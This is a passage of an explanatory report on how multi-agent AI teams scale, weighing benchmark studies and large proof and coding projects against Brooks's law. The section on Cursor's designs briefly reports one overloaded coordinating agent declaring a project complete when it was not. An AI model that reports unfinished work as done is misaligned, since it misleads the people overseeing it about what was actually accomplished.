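| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The percentages for teams are changes relative to one agent. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but the results differed greatly between work that divides well and work that doesn't. In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied a company's operations. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team instead assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already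 see.

The tight budget explains much of the damage. A single agent took about 7 turns, with some 670 tokens for each, while hybrid teams took about 44 turns, with only 110 tokens for each. The budget of 4,800 tokens is about 1% of what Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher's day of work. A laboratory that gave each agent a full day's tokens would avoid this shortage, though it would pay for the extra tokens.

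Kim and colleagues also found that teams usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 later cases. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Office work is an exception to the rule even in the table's averages.

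Part of the pattern could be statistical. Each of those 16 cases used only 20 tasks, so luck could easily raise or lower a single agent's score by 10 or 20 points. A lucky score puts the agent above the threshold and also makes any team look worse by comparison. A team also has less room to improve on an agent that already does well. The rule may still be useful for choosing how to run a given task, but it doesn't imply that stronger models will benefit less from teams when they work on harder problems.

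### Errors in teams without a checker

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't measure how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so independent teams failed about a fifth more often. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents.

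The final step in the independent teams combined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Wang and colleagues instead used their solitary agents to produce a pool of attempts from which a laboratory would keep the best. We can therefore infer little about that approach from a poor result for the independent teams.

Kim and colleagues then tried to predict success from the model's ability, the task and measures of coordination. Their formula accounts for about 37% of the variation in cases that were not used to fit it. A simpler formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing to the prediction. The full formula does better at ranking arrangements within a familiar set of tasks, where it picked the best one 87% of the time.

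### Splitting the information

When each agent has only part of the information, the agents have to coordinate. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 problems, three open models and groups of 2 to 100 agents. They split the data equally among the agents, measured how many of them ended with the right answer to the whole problem, and compared this with a single agent that saw all the data.

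On the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, each agent had to report just one partial result. On the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent might need data from any other. The table shows the results for one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents | Easiest: one agent with all the data | Easiest: team | Hardest: one agent with all the data | Hardest: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
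| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so even the single agent does worse further down the table. The fair comparison is therefore within each row. Splitting the data between two agents reduced success by 15% to 49% relative to the single agent, depending on the difficulty of the problem. Splitting it among fifty reduced success by 46% on the easiest problems, 80% on those of medium difficulty and 100% on the hardest.

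The agents had more trouble combining information into a correct answer than communicating it. In one case an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In another, 100 agents produced 12 different answers to a problem with one correct answer. Other agents collected all the data they needed but then made an arithmetic mistake. On the hardest problems, groups in which one agent emerged as leader did worse, because the leader could not handle so much information.

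This is strong evidence that current agents can be bad at assembling a result from scattered pieces, but weaker evidence about how they would perform in a research laboratory, which would have no reason to hide most of a file from each agent and would use an ordinary program to sort a list. The benchmark most resembles research when there is too much relevant material for any one agent to read, which might happen after thousands of agents have worked for a week.

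### Teams that talk in turn

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight copies of the same model. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first copy wrote the final answer. Each copy had a different personality and stated expertise. The models were small and large versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are now old.

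Teams of the small models did worse with each increase in the number of agents. With the large models, accuracy often rose to a peak near four agents and then fell. A longer conversation might itself confuse a model, so the researchers added neutral text to keep the length constant, but the peak remained. On questions about abstract algebra, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

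These percentages come from 17 questions asked three times each. The difference between four agents and eight is four answers out of 51, which could be chance. The claim that performance rises and then falls is also partly true by definition, because it applies only to "sufficiently driven" teams, meaning that at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent. This excludes teams that only get worse as they grow.

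Because the agents spoke in turn, eight of them took 24 turns to finish a discussion and saved no time. On hard mathematics problems, a single copy that reasoned step by step did much better than the team, because the discussion interrupted reasoning that one agent could have carried through. The study shows that adding opinions can make an answer worse, but not how many agents can usefully run separate experiments.

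### The number of tokens per agent

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) address Brooks directly in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalog, using a version of the model Kimi K2. They kept the instructions and the set of roles the same. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents for seven of the applications and with six for the other, but total token use kept rising as they added agents.

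The minimum near eight is not the best team size, as an invented example shows. Suppose planning an application takes 64,000 tokens however many agents there are, each agent uses another 10,000 tokens, and coordinating *n* agents takes 1,000 × *n*² tokens.

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 8 | 208,000 | 26,000 |
| 32 | 1,408,000 | 44,000 |

Tokens per agent are lowest with eight agents, although eight agents use nearly three times as many tokens in total as one agent to build the same application. The average falls at first only because the tokens used for planning are divided among more agents. It would also fall if most of the agents did nothing. Wu, Liang and Hu acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture how quickly the application is built or how well it works. The later rise in tokens per agent, however, fits Brooks's view that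 communication grows faster than the team.

They also built a version of Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator divides the work among specialists who rarely contact one another. On five applications, they compared it with MetaGPT, an older system that assigns agents the roles of a software company, and with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
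|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical team | 84% | 7,637 | 136 s |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 s |
| Surgical team | 86% | 7,437 | 215 s |
| Claude Code | 82% | 7,280 | 160 s |

The surgical team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so its better result may come more from the extra work than from its structure. The team did about as well as Claude Code but was slower, mostly because of one application. The researchers did not test whether the design still works with more agents. The design also differs from Brooks's proposal, in which the surgeon writes the program. This coordinator hands the writing to others and assembles what they produce, which is closer to the work of a project manager.

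When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned all the work, teams did worse than solitary agents on the three problems they report, because workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. On one problem, the best of ten managed teams scored below the average team without a manager. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that centralized teams did best at financial analysis. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A manager can plan the parts of a financial report in advance, but can't predict which of ten experiments will produce a discovery that the other workers need.

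### How much copies repeat one another

Kim and colleagues measured redundancy within their teams, which ranged from 0.41 for centralized teams to 0.50 for decentralized ones. They define redundancy in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed, so a value of 0.50 may not mean that half the work was duplicated. Greater redundancy was only weakly associated with failure. Some repetition is useful because it lets agents catch one another's mistakes.

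*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agents duplicated work even though they shared notes. Four agents were improving a software library, and two of them independently added the same feature to the same version of the code. Both noticed the overlap. One then posted a note naming the feature it would build next so that its teammates would avoid it, but the other built that feature too. They duplicated two features within 13 minutes, and neither of the second versions improved the best score. A shared record of finished work doesn't show what other agents are about to do, and a note about upcoming work helps only if the others read it in time.

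Assigning agents different roles can help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that worked separately, agents that shared what they learned, and agents that shared it while specializing in different kinds of research. The specialists' programs for AI chips ran in 2% to 28% less time than those of the separate agents, and in 1% to 34% less time than those of agents that only shared. These ranges imply that in at least one case, agents that only shared did worse than agents that worked separately.

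In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, fifty agents working alone achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that a hundred did. This doesn't necessarily mean that their work was heavily redundant. If scores follow a bell curve, fifty completely independent attempts should achieve about 90% of the improvement of a hundred. Adding agents helps less and less even if no two have the same idea, because the best result so far gets harder to beat.

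Laboratories should worry about the overlap in what copies of an agent fail to do. On the task of formalizing a proof, the best of a hundred agents working alone scored 19 out of 100, while the best team of ten scored 55. More independent copies would have added little, but copies that could build on one another's partial results got much further.

Teams also lose variety when their members copy one another. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Across the forums, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Wang and colleagues think this copying helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach too early, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Running ten separate teams limits the damage because a bad idea can't spread beyond one team. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*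 suggests periodically discarding the members' accumulated sessions. On one of its tasks, a team that did this finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs.

One way to add variety is to mix different models. Kim and colleagues tried this with 13 teams on web research. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points less on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Without one, they scored 2 points more, mainly because of their stronger members. This shows that adding a weaker model can hurt a team more than its different ideas help. The results leave open whether two equally capable models with different habits would do better than copies of either.

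### Whether training and newer models change the result

Developers have mostly trained models to work alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their ability when two of them share a job, and attributes the loss to poor coordination rather than poor programming. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents were told to help others and lost nothing by helping, and found that the more capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

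*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically for teamwork. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies, which communicate through a message board. Every agent received the same reward, based on the group's result, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel. Average scores on tests outside the training set rose from 46% to 52%, and the agents reviewed one another's work more often, even though a shared reward could have encouraged free-riding.

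With eight hires, the trained model scored higher than it did alone on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 rose by 3.6 percentage points. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, its score rose from 24% to 39%. Two models without this training did worse on 12 of the 16 tests when they worked in the same kind of organization. One of them came from the same base model as the trained model, so training is the most likely reason for the difference. Even the trained model did not benefit from a team on programming tests.

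Most of the gain came from using more tokens. A single agent that thought for longer, using as many tokens as the whole group, achieved about four fifths of the gain. But the researchers calculated that the group reached a similar score in about a third of the time. The difference in time matters most for Brooks's law, which concerns when a project finishes.

Training could also change how many agents are useful, but this experiment used no more than nine. Kimi K2.5 is another model trained for such work, but its training changes only the agent that directs the assistants. Zarov and colleagues say this is partly because it is hard to work out which agent deserves credit for a result.

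The evidence on whether newer models benefit from larger teams is mixed. When Kim and colleagues varied the group from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found that teams added little on problems the model could nearly solve alone, but still helped a lot on hard ones.

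A more capable model may thus need other agents less on any given problem but still benefit from them on harder ones. The peaks at four, seven or eight agents may not be lasting limits, because they come from older models on short tasks, and laboratories would give a stronger model harder work.

### Comparing the curves with Brooks's law

Several of these curves fall as Brooks would predict, but most of them have another explanation.

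| Experiment | Result as the group grows | Explanation other than group size |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, single teams | Best score falls between 64 and 100 agents | Limits of the forum and few runs |
| Kim and colleagues | Large gains or losses, depending on the task | A small fixed budget of tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | Success falls steadily | No agent sees all the data, and the amount of data grows |
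| Li and colleagues | Accuracy often peaks near four agents | Older models that take turns to speak |
| Wu, Liang and Hu | Tokens per agent are lowest near eight | A measure of cost instead of speed or quality |
| Zarov and colleagues | Teams help a trained model and hurt untrained ones | Lack of training for teamwork |

Wang and colleagues' results for single teams come closest to Brooks's law, because every agent had the same time and access to the same problem, yet the larger team achieved less by the deadline. Their results also support Brooks's remedy of dividing a large group into small teams, although their small teams competed to solve the same problem, while Brooks wanted each team to build a different part of one system.

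All these groups started work together, however, and Brooks's law is about people who join late. The closest case is the start of a project in the experiment by Zarov and colleagues. On a set of long tasks, organizations with two or four hires fell behind a single agent while they recruited and planned, so the extra agents would have made the result worse if the deadline had been ten minutes. The organizations overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes of calculated running time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours.

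A direct test would be easy to run because agents can be copied. Researchers could let identical teams work for six hours, add agents to half of them and compare the results at several later deadlines. They could also vary whether the newcomers receive an existing agent's context or have to read the project's notes, to measure how much of the training effort Brooks described remains.

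## Large AI collectives at work on research and software

No team in the experiments described so far had more than a hundred agents. Companies have since run larger groups, or small groups for longer, on real projects. The figures for three of the four projects below come from the developers. Press accounts of the Cohen–Lenstra proof describe the method but not its scale.

| Project | Agents at once | Running time | Reported cost | Final check |
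|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the formal version | Millions of dollars | Lean |
| Cohen–Lenstra proof (Google DeepMind) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Lean |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Test suites and real programs |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Several hundred in most runs | About a week | Not given | No complete check |

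Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it does not, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

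On September 1, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using a model still in training. Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. They asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, proving in about 50 hours that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, can break down in this way with no outside force. This led staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group of 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof had this help.

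Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about 100 agent-years, though the true figure may be lower because staff moved agents onto the problem during the run. The effort looks larger when measured by output. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which at Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens a day is 260,000 days of research, or roughly a thousand working years. Neither figure shows how long one agent would have needed, since an unknown share of the work was duplication or led nowhere.

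The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. If messages averaged 200 tokens, an agent that read them all would have read 540 million tokens, about forty times what the average agent wrote. Most agents therefore probably read only a small part of the discussion, which would have avoided most of the communication Brooks feared. OpenAI doesn't explain how agents chose what to read or whether the 10,000 formed smaller teams.

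OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

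### Whether the agents opened a direction

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the origin of the method. Scientific American reported his statement that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made significant progress on the problem in August. He alleged that rumors of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish, and that researchers there used a model to finish the work.

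OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted the effort, and says it later realized that the rumor concerned this pair. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also notes that the proofs differ significantly, and acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force.

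Whether Buckmaster or OpenAI is right, a very large group extended the work of a much smaller one, which is the division of labor that Wu and colleagues described in human science. The collective developed a direction that two people had opened, if Buckmaster is right. OpenAI says the agents found their own approach, but even on that account the 10,000 agents started from the Euler solution that about 100 had found. This is only one case, and OpenAI did not try 10,000 agents on Euler or only 100 on Navier–Stokes.

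The rumor may have mattered even if it contained no mathematics. A laboratory that hears someone has solved a famous problem has a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. People chose the problem here, and choosing the problem is part of opening a research direction.

### The Cohen–Lenstra proof

In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, produced by Cogentic, its team of agents running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4. In some number systems, a number can factor into primes in more than one way. The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails, and the conjecture predicts the statistics of these groups. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the result is that for one family of number systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, a part of the class group called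 the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, but not for any larger prime.

The fullest description of how the agents worked is in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). A coordinator splits the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents pursue them in parallel. The coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favor one approach. One set of reviewers looks for errors in each draft, while another compares drafts from the same round to find shared blind spots. Both treat every step as false until an agent has proved it. If they reject a draft, they still save any sound intermediate results in a permanent ledger, which also lists dead ends.

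The second set of reviewers is an imperfect defense against copies failing together, because these reviewers run on the same model as the agents they check. Lean does not share the model's blind spots. The ledger is meant to keep agents from repeating or losing work. Cogentic reached the answer in stages, first showing that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, then that it stays below a fixed limit, and finally that it equals 2.

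The number theorist Carlo Pagano guided the system, mostly without supplying the mathematics. According to 凤凰网, once Cogentic had the limit, the research team pushed it to look for the exact value, and Pagano understood the central idea only after studying the finished proof. He then generalized the idea to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to write a second paper.

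Cogentic's method combined existing tools in an unusual way. An element *x* of the 5-torsion satisfies 5*x* = 0. Cogentic replaced this condition with two simpler ones, *y* = 2*x* and 2*y* = −*x*, which let it join two copies of a geometric construction that already worked for 3. It controlled the remaining errors with homogeneous dynamics, the study of flows on spaces of lattices. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) that this tool rarely appears in this part of number theory. The agents found the combination, and Pagano turned it into a general method.

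Cogentic does not always need such a partner. A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers that the system wrote from the problem statements alone, according to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026). One gives the first method for factoring whole numbers that makes no random choices and provably runs in less than exponential time.

### Sixteen agents writing a compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much smaller group. In early 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no coordinator and sent one another no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding to the shared code a small text file that named the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

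This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this by changing the test without changing the team. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled. Different agents then found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Brooks had treated debugging as work that a manager can't divide, but here a better test let the agents divide it. However, the method needed a finished compiler to compare against, and a laboratory looking for an unknown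 result has no such reference.

Each of the project's nearly 2,000 sessions began as a newcomer would, with no memory of the work, and had to rely on notes that earlier sessions had left. Carlini says that agents spent significant time orienting themselves. Even so, a session cost only about $10 on average, which covered both the orientation and the work itself.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most test suites. The code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off, and toward the end of the project new features often broke old ones. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who calls AI coding an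 "automation of implementation" that makes design more important. A C compiler suits that kind of work because programmers have known for decades what one should do.

### How Cursor replaced equal peers

Cursor, which makes programming tools, also started with agents of equal status. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could lock and edit at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the whole project.

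Carlini's agents were also equals, but each locked one task at a time, so they blocked one another only when they chose the same task. Cursor's agents all had to wait for the same file, whatever their task. The compiler's tests also gave Carlini's agents a ready-made list of tasks, while Cursor's agents had to work out what a web browser needed. These differences probably explain much of why a team of equals worked better for the compiler, at least until the agents reached the Linux kernel.

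Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several more designs that Cursor tried. One had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, and workers under the executor, but it moved only as fast as its slowest worker. Another gave planning and supervision to a single agent, which became overloaded. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project complete when it wasn't.

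In the final design, a root planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them further. Planners write no code. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the program, without contact with other workers, and then reports to the planner that assigned the task. This keeps communication to a minimum, as Brooks's surgical teams were meant to.

Two attempts at strict quality control slowed the system down. Cursor had an agent check and merge every change, and with hundreds of workers this agent became a bottleneck. Cursor also required every change to be free of errors, so a single typo could halt progress while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor then removed the merging agent and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, to be fixed before any release.

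The machine was another limit, because hundreds of agents compiling the same large program overloaded its disk. In a later run, the agents split the program into self-contained parts, which greatly reduced the waiting and made the work several times faster. The studies of human programmers similarly found that large teams lose the least productivity when the product divides into independent pieces.

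The browser project reached about 1,000 commits an hour and needed no human intervention once it was running. People had spent a long time on the design and instructions beforehand, and their mistakes affected the result. An early version had a structure that could not be extended into a complete browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. Lin also says that the final design gives "linear scaling of token throughput", but tokens and commits measure only activity, as in the studies of GitHub. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code.

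Later in 2026, Cursor built a system that peaks at about 1,000 commits a second and has its own version-control software. The Decoder reports that it uses powerful models as planners and cheaper, faster ones as workers. Cursor still describes a coordination fault, which it calls "split-brain design", between planners that have no information about each other. Moving decisions from workers to planners has therefore moved some of the collisions to the planners too.

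### Answers that are cheap to check

A laboratory can tolerate thousands of failed attempts if a machine can recognize the one that succeeds. OpenAI used Lean to check its finished proof, and DeepMind reports doing the same. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a project that relies on this kind of checking throughout. Researchers write a specification and start independent teams of agents, organized however they like. A shared wiki holds the best verified solution to each problem, and teams discuss unproven ideas in scheduled forums, but an idea counts as a result only once the verifier accepts it. The researchers review only the specification, so the amount they have to check doesn't grow with the number of agents.

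Checking is less reliable when it depends on other models' opinions. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a rare published account of failure, describes a group of agents searching for a proof. In one round, an agent wrongly declared the problem solved, and three models were assigned to review its argument. Two found it faulty. A technical error prevented the third from responding, but the system recorded a rejection, so the result looked unanimous. The verdict was right, but the same rule would count a technical error as a vote against a correct proof.

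New methods for training AI take more resources to check than proofs do, because someone has to run the experiments. In a July 2026 evaluation, agents could do the engineering of AI research but struggled with other critical parts of the process. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

That evaluation tested whether agents can do research, not how team size affects it, so it doesn't show that a larger collective would also have failed. But checks that take a lot of resources could be a serious problem in a collective. If a thousand agents read an exaggerated report and none repeats the experiment, they may all build on a gain that doesn't exist.

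### The value of the last thousand agents

None of these developers reports rerunning its project with fewer agents. For Navier–Stokes, we can use the parallelization exponent λ to work out how long smaller groups would have taken to do what 10,000 agents did in 88 hours.

| Agents | Time if λ is 0.3 | Time if λ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 9,000 | 91 hours | 95 hours |
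| 100 | 15 days | 116 days |

The single run that OpenAI reported fits both columns equally well. It also fits a λ below zero, which would mean that the last thousand agents delayed the proof. A second run with 9,000 agents would add little information, because luck could easily change the time by more than a few hours. A run with 100 agents would be far more informative and cost less per day, but a company racing to solve a famous problem has no reason to wait weeks for the answer.

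The successes are also a selected sample, because a company that puts 10,000 agents on a problem for a week and gets nothing doesn't have to report it. OpenAI used about 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and its announcement reports only one solution among them, the Euler result. Staff cut some of those efforts short, so they are not a fair measure of how often large collectives fail. Carlini and Lin are candid about designs that didn't work, but each was writing about a project that eventually produced a result.
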